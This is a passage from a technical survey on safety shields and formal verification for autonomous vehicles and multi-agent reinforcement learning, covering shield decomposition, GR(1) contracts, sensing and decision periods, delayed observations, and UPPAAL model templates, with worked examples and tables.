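Splitting a central shield into local ones rules out few additional actions when agents rarely compete for the same space. Two agents on a grid, with five actions each, have 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and the local shields allowed 22.07. In a second task, where the agents have momentum and can't stop immediately, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81.

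The momentum task also shows why a shield may need a memory. When the agents saw only their relative positions, unshielded agents broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test runs from random starts. Shielded agents never broke it, because the shield worked out the speeds from successive positions. Each agent must update its copy of that memory without knowing what the others did, so the algorithm rejects any action that would make this impossible.

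Computing the central shield for the grid task took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. The central shield had 71,130 states before cleanup, with only two agents. The computation needed for splitting grows in proportion to the size of the central shield, which tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. Melcer and his co-authors report writing several versions of their models, each with subtle but serious bugs, before they had accurate ones.

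### Agents that see different things

That method requires every agent to receive the same safety-relevant information, which cars at a junction rarely do. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this requirement. An agent that can't distinguish several states may then take only actions that are on its list in all of them, and sometimes there are no such actions.

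Suppose two agents must choose matching actions in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 2 always takes one action, agent 1 can adapt to the state, but if agent 1 never varies its action, agent 2 has to guess. At a junction, the driver whose view is blocked would follow a fixed rule, and the driver with a clear view would adjust.

The number of ways to assign such roles grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the problem as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The general problem is undecidable, so their algorithm, which always stops, sometimes reports failure even though a shield may exist.

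They tested it with two agents that see only neighbouring cells unless one of them switches on a flashlight, which then has to recharge. Only the SAT-based method produced local shields for this task. On a 6 × 6 grid with a recharge time of three steps, agents with these shields scored 65.4 on average, or 74.9 when the shield remembered one previous step. Agents with a central shield scored 84.7. With a recharge time of six steps, these three scores fell to −23.8, 30.0 and 76.9. Agents without a shield scored about 83 in both cases but caused between five and eight safety violations per 100 runs. Guaranteeing safety without communication therefore lowered the scores more when the agents could see less.

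This method also starts from a central shield, so it has the same problem of scale.

### Calculating a missing promise

In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) calculate promises instead of searching through thousands of candidates. Each contract belongs to a component, such as one part of a car's control system, and consists of assumptions about the component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

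The contracts use a format called GR(1), whose clauses state what holds at the start, what always holds, or what happens again and again. Clauses of the last kind can require a car to keep making progress, which the safety logic of the crossing example can't express.

The tool automates two main operations. Composition takes the contracts of connected components and returns a contract for the whole system. Quotient takes a target for the system and the contract of an existing component, and returns what the missing component must promise.

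Both operations have to remove internal signals, such as the speed command that one component sends to another. An assumption must hold for every value the signal could take, while a guarantee need only cover values that can occur. The tool writes out the clauses over a few consecutive time steps, with a separate copy of each signal for each step, and a solver removes the copies.

The main example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and sends a speed command, and the vehicle's speed one second later is within 0.5 m/s of that command. A warning applies when d is between 10 and 15 m, and an urgent warning applies when d is 10 m or less.

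Composing the two components revealed that the obstacle must be at least 20 m away whenever no warning is active, a condition that neither component states. At 18 m, for example, there is no warning and the supervisor may command any speed from 1.8 to 3.6 m/s, but the vehicle assumes that a command to keep moving is at least 2 m/s.

For the quotient, the target was that the car never drives fast enough to come within 1 m of the obstacle in the next second, and that it repeatedly reaches 1.5 m/s when the road is clear. Allowing for the tracking error of 0.5 m/s, the tool derived that the supervisor must never command more than d − 1.5 and must repeatedly command at least 2 m/s. The existing supervisor meets both requirements. The two operations together took 0.93 seconds on a laptop-class processor.

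The explosion returns as the number of internal signals grows. In a test with yes-or-no signals, removing two took 0.06 seconds, four took 0.7 seconds and six took 27 seconds, while eight exceeded the ten-minute limit. With real-valued signals, removing up to eight took less than 0.8 seconds. A designer can therefore keep the calculation short by passing few yes-or-no signals between components.

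Long chains take less computation, because the tool removes the signals one connection at a time. It combined eight stages in 2.8 seconds. Each stage accepted inputs from 0 to 100 and could shift the signal by 0.5, and the resulting contract correctly limited the first input to between 3.5 and 96.5.

The results are sound but often stricter or weaker than necessary, because an exact answer may not fit the GR(1) format. Narter and colleagues independently checked 16,000 results on small random problems and found none unsound. Among the problems with a non-trivial answer, 35% of the assumptions and 79% of the guarantees were exact. An assumption that is too strict can make a designer reject components that would work safely together.

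The braking example is also simpler than two cars at a crossing. Its components form a chain, in which the supervisor commands the vehicle and the vehicle's speed is used to predict the remaining distance. The measured distance is an outside input that the car's movement doesn't change, so the contract applies to each second separately and doesn't prove that the car can stop over several seconds.

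## Sensing period and decision period

In the platoon, each car reads its speed and gap once a second and chooses an acceleration at the same moment. A model can also have the car read its surroundings more often than it chooses an action. Choosing less often leaves the tool fewer action sequences to explore, but the car then has to keep a larger gap. If the car senses rarely, the model can miss a collision.

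### Five lengths of time

The sensing period S is the time between consecutive readings of the vehicle's state and surroundings. The decision period D is the time between consecutive choices of action. The vehicle continues each action until the next choice, so if it chooses to brake at 2 m/s², it brakes at that rate throughout D.

| Length of time | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing period S | time between two readings | 0.1 s |
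| Decision period D | time between two choices of action | 1 s |
| Delay | time from a reading until the action based on it takes effect | 0.2 s |
| Integration step | time step in which the tool calculates the vehicle's motion | 0.01 s |
| Horizon H | length of time the model covers | 10 s |

With these example values, the controller gets 100 readings and makes ten decisions, while the tool calculates 1,000 small steps of motion.

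The integration step affects only the tool's arithmetic. Gu updates a car's speed first and then uses the new speed to update its position. For a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s², this method gives a stopping distance of 39 m with a step of 0.1 s and 39.9 m with 0.01 s. The true distance is 40 m, so a coarse step makes the car look slightly safer than it is.

Delay comes from computation, data transmission and slow brakes, whereas a designer chooses the sensing and decision periods. But these periods can also affect delay. Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, list a low sampling rate among the causes of delay, because a controller can't respond to a change until it has sensed it. If a car senses every 0.4 s and decides every second, its decision at 1 s relies on a reading from 0.8 s. If the decision period is a multiple of the sensing period, every decision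 can use a fresh reading.

The periods can vary. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) assumes only that the car's controller runs at least once every T seconds, while the other car may change its behaviour at any time.

### Counting action sequences

The argument for a longer decision period has four premises:

1. At each decision, the controller can choose among at most A actions.
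2. It makes no choice between decisions.
3. A horizon H contains H/D decisions.
4. The work of the search grows with the number of action sequences.

With A possible actions, a horizon H and a decision period D, there are at most A^(H/D) action sequences. Doubling D reduces this limit to its square root. With five actions and a horizon of ten time units, there are at most 9,765,625 sequences at D = 1, 3,125 at D = 2 and 25 at D = 5.

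The fourth premise often fails, because different sequences can lead to the same state. Suppose a car on a straight road chooses an acceleration of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 m/s² every second for ten seconds. Its speed can change by any whole number from −20 to 20 m/s. Its position can differ by up to 100 m either way from where it would be at constant speed. This difference is a whole number of metres if the change in speed is even, and a whole number plus a half if it is odd. The 9,765,625 sequences therefore end in at most 8,221 combinations of speed and position. With a choice every two seconds, the same calculation gives at most 1,061. Doubling the decision period thus reduces the number of sequences by a factor of 3,125, but reduces the limit on end states by a factor of only about 8.

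Readings between decisions also create states. Suppose the rear car in the two-car model still senses every second but decides every two seconds. Halfway through a decision period, the state must include the acceleration in force, which has three possible values. Each combination of speeds and gap can occur in four versions, one at a decision and three halfway, which raises the limit from 50,944 states to 203,776. In a model whose sequences merge this well, a longer decision period can make the state space larger.

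The rear car's decision period also doesn't affect the other vehicles. If the front car can change its acceleration every second, it has the same number of possible acceleration sequences no matter how rarely the rear car decides, and each additional car in the platoon still multiplies the number of states by 3,184.

The saving is therefore largest when the car steers and accelerates in two dimensions, so its different sequences of decisions seldom lead to the same state, and the other vehicles follow recorded trajectories. Many CommonRoad scenarios are like this, and Gu's UPPAAL model templates for them have separate sensing and decision periods.

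A shield for a long decision period also gives a safe way to drive with a shorter one that divides it exactly, because the car can repeat the same action until the longer period ends. The reverse doesn't hold, so there may be a shield at D = 1 even if a tool finds none at D = 2. Gu therefore suggests starting with a long decision period and an ordinary sensing period. If a shield exists, the designer can divide the journey at the decision points and refine each part. If none does, a shorter decision period gives the car more chances to avoid collisions.

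### The gap a slow decision needs

Suppose two cars drive at the same speed v and have equal brakes. The rear car decides to hold its speed, and immediately afterwards the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car can't respond until its next decision, so it travels v × D before it starts to brake, where D is the decision period. It then needs the same braking distance as the front car, so holding its speed is safe only if the gap is at least v × D, or slightly more if the cars must not touch. At 20 m/s, that is 20 m for a decision period of one second and 40 m for two.

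The small table of safe gaps near the start follows the same pattern. When both cars travel at 2 m/s, the rear car may hold its speed if the gap is at least 3 m, the smallest whole number of metres above 2 × 1.

Accelerating needs a larger gap. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a general rule for following another car, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f, the safe gap is

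v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration, b the braking it is sure to apply after responding, and B the hardest braking of the front car. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, the rear car may do anything during the response time, and the worst it can do is accelerate as hard as possible.

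The table uses the decision period as the response time. Both cars drive at 20 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², and the rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Decision period | Gap to hold speed | Gap to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 14.4 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 29.4 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 61.6 m |

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If all cars are 4.5 m long and drive at 20 m/s with the smallest safe gap, a lane can carry about 2,900 cars an hour at D = 1 s, but only about 1,600 at D = 2 s.

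A fixed rule can shorten the car's reaction time. If the car brakes automatically whenever a reading shows that the gap is too small, its reaction time depends on the sensing period instead of the decision period. The rule gives the controller no additional choice, so it doesn't increase A^(H/D). The model must still include the rule, or the tool would check a car that behaves differently from the real one.

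*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a safety controller with two such thresholds. The larger is the minimal safe distance for one execution cycle, the longest time between two decisions. While the car is at least this far from the critical position, the controller accepts the acceleration that the normal driving software requests. Below that distance, it brakes. The proof relies on the smaller threshold, the distance from which the car can still stop if it brakes at once. For a stationary obstacle and the car in the table, the smaller threshold is 40 m. With one second between decisions, the larger is 69.4 m, since the car could accelerate for a second before it brakes.

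These rules come from proofs, which cover every value of the decision period at once. Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified car at position p that chooses its speed v directly and must stay at positions above 0. The controller may choose v only if p + T × v > 0, where T is the decision period. At p = 10 m, the car may reverse at just under 10 m/s if T is one second, and at just under 5 m/s if T is two. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the car stays safe forever for any positive T. They do the same for a more realistic model of two cars in one lane, whose reaction time and braking power may vary during the drive.

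This kind of proof avoids the explosion because it does not enumerate states. However, someone has to find a condition that every cycle preserves, such as p > 0 in the simplified example, and this becomes harder as the traffic becomes more complicated. Model checking does not require such a condition, but it has to be repeated for each new decision period.

### Collisions between two readings

Many tools check for collisions only at separate moments. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a driving simulator built on the CommonRoad scenarios, checks once per control cycle whether vehicles overlap, using only their current positions. If the sensing period is too long, a model can miss a collision. Gu gives this as a reason to analyse the model before any learning starts.

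Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long, drive towards each other in the same lane at 15 m/s each. In the model they are rectangles that can pass through one another. Their closing speed is 30 m/s, and they move 9 m relative to each other from when their front bumpers meet to when their rear bumpers separate. The overlap lasts 0.3 s, so the model can miss it if the readings are more than 0.3 s apart. With readings every 0.5 s, the cars can be 3 m apart at one reading and 3 m past each other at the next.

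Sensing more often makes missed collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because two cars that clip each other's corners at a crossing may overlap for only a few milliseconds. Enlarging the collision zone solves this. Every moment lies within S/2 of some reading, where S is the sensing period. If the cars' relative speed is at most w, the distance between them can change by at most w × S/2 in that time. So if the cars touch at any moment, their distance at the nearest reading is at most w × S/2, and a model that counts every such distance as a collision can't miss a real one. At a relative speed of 30 m/s, the margin is 7.5 m for readings every 0.5 s and 1.5 m for readings every 0.1 s.

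The margin also produces false alarms. On an ordinary two-lane road, oncoming cars pass with perhaps 1.5 m between their sides, so a margin of 7.5 m in every direction would trigger an alarm for every oncoming car. The designer can instead set a separate margin for each direction. If the cars stay parallel and drift sideways at no more than 1 m/s relative to each other, readings every 0.5 s require a margin of 7.5 m lengthwise but only 0.25 m sideways. For turning cars, w must also account for the speed of their corners as they swing round.

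Another remedy is to reconstruct the motion between readings. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that must respond to sudden hazards, notes that such models typically predict their positions only twice a second. It therefore connects the predicted positions by straight lines and checks for collisions along them. The straight lines ignore acceleration, but if the relative acceleration is at most 10 m/s², the resulting error is at most 10 × 0.5²/8, or about 0.31 m. A margin of that size along the lines can replace the 7.5 m margin needed when checking only at the readings.

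*Search-Based Online Trajectory Planning for Car-like Robots in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2020) follows the same approach for a planner. The planner subtracts the robot's path from the obstacle's to get the obstacle's path relative to the robot, then approximates this relative path with line segments. The error in the calculated minimum distance is bounded, so the planner can verify that the whole interval is safe.

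A margin added for another purpose doesn't automatically cover the time between readings. *ColNav* (2026) tests collision checkers in a planner that looks 3 s ahead in steps of 0.3 s. Some of the checkers inflate the obstacles to allow for uncertainty about their movement and then test at separate moments. Such a margin also rules out collisions between steps only if at least w × S/2 of it is left after allowing for the uncertainty. Another checker tests the whole volume that the robot sweeps through.

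The number of action sequences, A^(H/D), doesn't depend on the sensing period S, so sensing more often only adds states along each sequence. This is the main reason for giving the two periods different lengths.

### Grids that advance by one decision period

The grid-based shields of Brorholt and colleagues store no states between decisions, because each simulation starts from a sample point in a grid cell and runs for one decision period. The cruise-control example has 1.5 million cells, three actions and 64 sample points per cell (four along each of three variables), so it needs about 288 million simulations, before counting the front car's choices. The number of simulations doesn't depend on the length of the decision period. The usable cruise-control shields took between 13 and 36 minutes to compute, depending on the number of sample points.

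A longer period spreads the outcomes over more cells. In the cruise-control grid, each cell spans 0.5 m/s in each car's speed and 0.5 m in the gap, so the difference between the two speeds varies by 1 m/s within a cell. Even if both cars hold their speed, the possible gaps cover 1.5 m after one second, or three to four cells. They cover 2.5 m after two seconds and 5.5 m, or eleven to twelve cells, after five seconds. The front car's choices spread them further. The shield forbids an action if any of these cells is bad, so it forbids more actions when the period is longer. Smaller cells would compensate, but they increase the number of cells in the grid.

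A very short period causes the opposite problem. If the rear car brakes at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, it slows by only 0.2 m/s, which is less than the side of a cell, so it may stay in the same speed cell. Because the shield is designed for the worst case, it must allow for this happening at every decision, as if the car never slowed down. A braking car is sure to leave its speed cell only if the period is at least 0.25 s. With sides of 0.5, the grid therefore works best with a moderate decision period, and deciding more often requires finer cells.

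The sample points can miss a transition, as happened in a model of a voltage converter. With cells of side 0.05 and two points per variable, the algorithm produced a shield, and tests found no unsafe run. With three or four points, the extra simulations reached cells that the first ones had missed, so the algorithm classed the starting state as unsafe. In the bouncing-ball example, a controller decides every 0.1 s whether to hit the ball. With three points per variable and cells of side 1 or less, more than 99% of 100 million random test steps ended in a cell that the algorithm had recorded.

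JuliaReach, the tool that calculates guaranteed outcomes, avoids missed transitions, but the number of steps it calculates grows in proportion to the period. With the time step of 0.001 s that the ball needed, it calculates 100 steps for each period of 0.1 s and would need 1,000 for a period of one second.

A grid can also miss a collision in the middle of a decision period, because the method checks safety only at the decisions. The usual solution is to give the model a crash location that a run can't leave, so that any collision during the simulation still shows at the next decision. Uppaal Coshy, the tool that automates the method, has to test sample points in each cell for other properties, but for a crash location a single point shows exactly whether the cell is unsafe.

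Uppaal Coshy also drops the fixed decision period and simulates until the controller next has a choice. In its example, a ball's controller decides at random intervals between 0.05 and 0.1 s, and the resulting shield differs slightly from the one for a fixed 0.1 s period.

Shields for the standard ball and three other models took between 0.1 s and 24 minutes to compute, and none had an unsafe run in 10,000 tests. The paper's summary of the four models gives a safety probability of at least 99.47%, with 99% confidence. But zero failures in 10,000 runs imply a lower bound of about 99.947%, which matches the paper's result for the ball. The 2023 shields have a higher bound, 99.9995%, because Brorholt and colleagues tested each on a million runs.

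The tool can also shrink a finished shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. For the ball, this reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds, which matters for a small computer in a vehicle. Brorholt and colleagues reduced the number of cells further, to 1,300, by replacing the ball's height with its mechanical energy. The shield then took five seconds to compute instead of 218. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the outcomes don't spread in that variable, however long the period is. For two cars with equal brakes, the gap that would remain if both braked to a standstill also stays constant while both are braking.

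### Delay

A controller with a long decision period can still base each decision on the current state, but a delay forces it to use an old one. If a car at 20 m/s decides every second and each action takes effect 0.5 s after the sensor reading it is based on, the car can take up to 1.5 s to respond when the car in front brakes. It then needs a gap of 30 m to hold its speed, instead of 20 m without the delay.

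*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) computes shields for systems with delayed observations. With a delay of δ steps, the shield receives the state from δ steps ago and stores the δ actions chosen since. It allows an action only if that action is safe in every state the system could now be in. For example, if another car was driving at 10 m/s when observed 1.5 s ago and can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², its speed may now be anywhere from 7 to 13 m/s, and its position may be up to 2.25 m ahead of or behind where it would be at constant speed.

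The memory multiplies the number of cases by A for each step of delay. To limit this growth, the algorithm solves the game without delay first, then with a delay of one step, then two. If the controller can't guarantee safety from a state with a short delay, it can't with a longer one either, so the algorithm discards such states as it goes.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scenario, two cars approach an intersection. The model records each car's distance in steps of 2 m up to 100 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations. Each step lasts 0.5 s, and the controlled car can accelerate, brake or coast. In the other scenario, a car approaches pedestrians at a crossing. The table gives the computing times from Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

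| Delay | Combinations of pending actions | Two cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 3 | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 9 | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 27 | 167 s | 119 s |

The first step of delay multiplies the time by about nine for the two cars, and each further step multiplies it by about 3.5, slightly more than the number of actions. At that rate, a delay of 5 s, or ten steps, would take more than a week.

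A longer decision period shrinks the state space by reducing the number of pending actions. With a delay of 1.5 s, three actions are pending if the car decides every 0.5 s, but only one if it decides every 1.5 s. The number of possible combinations of pending actions falls from 27 to 3. However, the car takes longer to react, since the decision period and the delay add up.

The shields prevented every collision in the simulated scenarios. They braked earlier when the delay was longer. They often switched on and off during a single approach, because the other car rarely behaved as in the worst case that the shield guarded against. In the pedestrian scenario, the car sometimes entered states where the shield allowed no action, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid, but it never broke the safety rule. In a separate test on a grid, a robot collected treasure while avoiding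 a child who chased it. With a shield that removed unsafe actions in advance, its average score fell from 50.1 without delay to 30.2 with a delay of three steps.

Larsen and Zimmermann examine delay in timed games, where the controller schedules actions that take effect later. In one example, a box on a conveyor belt spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and the controller must kick it off the belt at the fourth. The controller can schedule a kick 13 or 22 seconds ahead. The box reaches the fourth station 16 to 20 seconds after it arrives at the second and leaves after 24 to 30 seconds, so it is certain to be there from 20 to 24 seconds. A kick scheduled 22 seconds ahead when the box arrives at the second station therefore always works. If the stay at each station can be as short as 6 seconds, the box may leave the fourth station after 18 seconds or take 20 to reach it, so no fixed time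 is safe and no strategy is guaranteed to work.

They prove that no algorithm can solve all such games if any number of actions may be pending at once. If that number is limited, the problem is decidable, although their algorithm takes doubly exponential time. It converts the game into an ordinary timed game, which UPPAAL can solve. A minimum time between decisions limits the number of pending actions if the delay is also limited, as with the three pending actions in the car example.

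### Actions that last several steps

The decision period can also depend on events. A car might choose "drive to the next intersection" and make no other choice until it arrives. In reinforcement learning, such an action is called an option. It is made up of smaller steps that follow a fixed policy until a stopping condition holds. Each step corresponds to a sensing period, and the whole option corresponds to a decision period.

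A shield for options must consider everything that can happen before the option ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the whole option is safe. It uses a set of rules to get the probability that each step is safe, multiplies these probabilities along the option, and averages the results over the ways the option can unfold. If an option has ten steps and each has a 99% chance of being safe, the option has about a 90% chance of being safe.

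Calculating the average directly would require a model of the environment, so the method avoids this by using a recursive form. The safety of an option from the present state equals the safety of its next step, multiplied by 1 if the option then ends, or by the option's safety from the new state if it continues. If no option lasts longer than N steps, repeating this calculation at most N times gives the one correct answer, whatever the starting guess. The learning program approximates the calculation from observed steps, either in a separate phase beforehand or while it learns the task.

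The tests used simulated city maps in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. The agent has four options, each of which drives it to the next intersection in one direction. On one map, the agent has a 30% chance at every step of repeating its previous movement instead of the one it chose, so it may be unable to stop if it brakes too late. On that map, learning the safety estimates before training led to 98% fewer violations than a shield that looked only one step ahead, and learning them during training led to 75% fewer. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield never learned to reach the goal.

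The method makes unsafe options less likely instead of forbidding them, so it doesn't produce a shield in the strict sense. If an agent is equally inclined towards an option that is certainly safe and one with a 10% chance of being safe, it will still choose the second about 9% of the time. The safety estimates also come from experience, so they can be wrong in situations the agent has rarely encountered. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, gave the agent predefined options, and propose testing the method next in more realistic driving simulators.

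## UPPAAL templates with separate sensing and decision periods

CommonUppRoad models each CommonRoad scenario by filling in templates, so the models don't have to be built by hand. According to UPPAAL's *Templates*, a template is a timed automaton that can have its own parameters, variables and functions. Filling in the parameters turns it into a process, which is one running component of the model. In an example from UPPAAL's *Template Instantiation*, the line S = R(x, 1) fills in the two parameters of template R to make the process S. One template for a moving obstacle can therefore serve every vehicle in a scenario, each with its own list of waypoints.

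### Model templates and controller templates

Finkbeiner and Peter (2012), in *Template-based Controller Synthesis for Timed Systems*, use "template" in a different sense, for a description of the controller. The designer fixes the controller's locations and possible edges in advance, and yes-or-no parameters determine which edges the finished controller keeps. The task is to find parameter values that prevent the controlled system from reaching a bad state.

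In their simplest family of templates, every location has an edge to every location, including itself, for each action. With two actions, a template with two locations has 8 edges and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible controllers. With three locations, it has 18 edges and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible controllers.

The algorithm tests candidates in groups instead of one at a time. It first allows every step that at least one candidate in the group allows. If the system still can't reach a bad state, every candidate in the group is safe. It also checks whether the steps that all the candidates share are enough to lead from the start to a bad state. If they are, no candidate is safe. If neither is the case, the algorithm narrows the group and tries again.

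This problem is PSPACE-complete, and so easier than the timed games described earlier. For a controller that sees only some events, synthesis without a template is undecidable, or 2EXPTIME-complete if the designer limits the number and precision of the controller's clocks. However, a controller built from a template can remember only what its few locations can represent. If no parameter values work, a larger template may still contain a safe controller, so Finkbeiner and Peter start with a small one and add locations.

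CommonUppRoad's templates describe how the car moves, when it reads its surroundings and which actions it has. The search can still choose any action in any state. The templates save modelling work, but computing a shield remains as hard as solving any other timed game.

### The first template: one period for everything

In the first version of CommonUppRoad, by Gu and colleagues, a Python program reads the scenario file and writes the road, the stationary obstacles and the goal into the model as constants. It describes each stretch of lane with two lists of points, one for the left edge and one for the right.

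Two functions use this data to test whether a state is safe. The function offroad() calculates the car's corners and checks whether they lie within the lanes. It searches the whole road network each time, which Gu and colleagues say is often unnecessary. The function collide() covers each vehicle with a row of circles and compares the smallest distance between the centres with a fixed margin.

The circles make the test slightly too strict. Three circles covering a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide each need a radius of about 1.17 m, so they extend 0.27 m beyond each side. With a margin of two radii, the function would report a collision whenever two cars pass each other with less than about 0.54 m between them.

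The model consists of three automata. The first waits for exactly one period and then triggers everything else without letting any time pass. The second describes the vehicle's motion with differential equations and copies the current values at each sensor reading. The third represents the car's possible actions as controllable edges. Its sensor readings are uncontrollable edges because the planner has no choice to make during a reading.

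The planner therefore chooses an action at every sensor reading. If a designer makes readings more frequent to avoid missing a collision, the planner also makes more decisions, which creates many more action sequences. Gu and colleagues note that UPPAAL doesn't require perception and control to happen together. The first template also offered only two turning speeds, one to each side.

### Timer, Controller, Action and Dynamics

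Gu's redesign models the car with four templates. Three are timed automata that represent the car's software. Timer determines when things happen, Controller reads and decides, and Action sets the chosen value. The fourth, Dynamics, represents the car's physical motion.

The automata communicate by broadcast signals. The sender never has to wait, and every automaton ready to receive the signal moves at the same moment. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the sender's updates run first, followed by the receivers' in the order the model lists them. If the obstacles and the controller update on the same signal, the designer should therefore list the obstacles first, or the controller will use their old positions.

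Suppose the car senses every 0.5 s and decides every second. At the start, it is driving at 8 m/s and chooses to turn left at 0.2 radians per second and to change its acceleration by −2 m/s³. After half a second, only a reading is due:

1. Timer leaves its waiting location for an urgent location, where no time can pass.
2. Timer sends the sensing signal and returns to its waiting location. Controller receives the signal and runs the function sense(), which updates the stored position, speed, acceleration and heading.

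Action does nothing, so the car keeps turning and braking as before. This step has only one possible outcome, so it adds states to each run without adding choices.

After one second, both a reading and a decision are due:

1. Timer moves to the urgent location, as before.
2. Timer sends the sensing signal and moves to a second urgent location. Controller runs sense().
3. Timer sends the decision signal and returns to its waiting location. Controller moves to a committed location, which also stops time and must be left by the model's very next transition.
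4. Controller signals which kind of action is due and moves to an urgent location. Action moves to a committed location.
5. Action picks a value, stores it and returns to its starting location. Controller can then continue.

The reading comes first, so the decision uses the current state. The committed locations make the choice and its execution a single unit, so no other automaton can act between them. Without these locations, the model checker would also have to explore the orders in which other vehicles' transitions could occur between the choice and its execution.

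In step 5, the template has a single edge whose label selects a whole number a between a lower and an upper limit. The search treats each value of a as a separate transition, which lets the redesign replace two turning speeds with a nearly continuous range.

The number of possible action sequences depends on how finely the model divides the car's turn rate. If the car can turn at up to 0.4 radians per second in either direction, steps of 0.1 give 9 choices per decision, and three decisions give 729 sequences. Steps of 0.0001 give 8,001 choices and about 5 × 10¹¹ sequences. The designer can store the car's state to four decimal places and still offer few actions, for example by letting an integer `a` run from −4 to 4 and storing the turn rate as 1,000 × `a`.

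Dynamics holds the car's coordinates x and y, speed v, acceleration acc and heading as continuous variables. Their rates of change are

x′ = v cos(heading), y′ = v sin(heading), v′ = acc, acc′ = jerk, heading′ = turning rate

The actions set only the last two rates, jerk and turning rate. Between decisions, both stay the same while the other quantities keep changing.

A separate template describes moving obstacles. Each obstacle follows a recorded trajectory and changes its speed and heading instantly at each waypoint. Gu accepts these jumps because the car's software receives obstacle data only at discrete moments. A designer can also give an obstacle a choice of speeds. Exhaustive search covers all of these speeds, while learning and statistical model checking sample one uniformly at random.

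### Why the model stores the car twice

The variables in Dynamics are hybrid clocks, which UPPAAL introduced in July 2014. According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, they are ignored in model checking and used only for statistical model checking.

The exhaustive search has to ignore hybrid clocks because zones can't represent them. If the car's state were stored only in hybrid clocks, the search would have no information about its position, and steering and braking wouldn't affect it, so it couldn't compute a shield. Gu therefore keeps a second copy of the car's position, speed, acceleration and heading as integers. The exhaustive search uses only the integers, while simulations track both copies and can compare them.

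UPPAAL's older cruise-control example also has two copies, and they agree exactly at every whole second because a simple formula gives the change in the gap, which is always a whole number of metres. A car that steers has no such formula, because its direction changes while it moves.

UPPAAL Coshy, the version that computes shields on a grid, avoids the second copy. Its first prototype appeared in July 2025, and UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page lists a second release from May 2026. The user must divide the range of each continuous variable into intervals, according to UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*. With 100 intervals for each of the five variables in Dynamics, the grid would have 10¹⁰ cells, and the tool would have to simulate from all of them. The integer model also has a large state space, but the search only visits states the car can reach from its starting point.

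### Decimals as integers

Each integer stands for a decimal number multiplied by a fixed scale. With a scale of 10⁻⁴, the integer 21200 represents

21200 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.12

The scale is a constant, so the state stores only the integer. The function i2d converts an integer to a decimal number by multiplying by the scale, and d2i converts it back by dividing.

According to UPPAAL's documentation, integers range from −32,768 to 32,767 by default, and a value outside that range aborts the verification. With positions stored in units of 10⁻⁴ m, the car could travel only 3.2767 m from the origin. At 8 m/s, it would exceed that distance before the first reading at 0.5 s. To cover 1 km in each direction, the designer has to declare a range from −10,000,000 to 10,000,000.

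A coarse scale causes more subtle errors. Suppose the model stores one decimal place and senses every 0.1 s. A car that turns at 0.4 radians per second changes its heading by only 0.04 radians between readings. Whether d2i rounds or cuts off extra digits, a heading of 0 stays 0 after every reading. The car drives straight on in the integer model but leaves its lane in the continuous one. Sensing more often makes the error worse, because each change is smaller. An extra decimal place would solve the problem but enlarge the state space.

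### One step of numerical integration

Despite its name, sense() doesn't read the hybrid clocks. It starts from the integers it stored last time and calculates where the car should be now. It divides the sensing period into 1/G equal steps, where G is a fraction that the designer chooses. With a sensing period of 0.5 s and G = 0.1, there are ten steps of 0.05 s. In each step, the function updates the variables in this order, with h as the length of the step:

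1. acc becomes acc + jerk × h
2. heading becomes heading + turning rate × h
3. v becomes v + acc × h
4. x becomes x + v × cos(heading) × h
5. y becomes y + v × sin(heading) × h

The car in the example starts at x = 0 and y = 0, drives at 8 m/s, and has a jerk of −2 m/s³ and a turning rate of 0.2 radians per second. In the first 0.05 s step, its acceleration becomes 0 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.1 m/s² and its heading becomes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 radians. Its speed becomes 8 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 7.995 m/s. It moves 7.995 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3998 m, almost entirely along x.

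The table compares the result after all ten steps with the exact solution of the equations.

| Variable | After one step | After ten steps | Exact value at 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Heading (radians) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed (m/s) | 7.995 | 7.725 | 7.75 |
| x (m) | 0.3997 | 3.9375 | 3.9518 |
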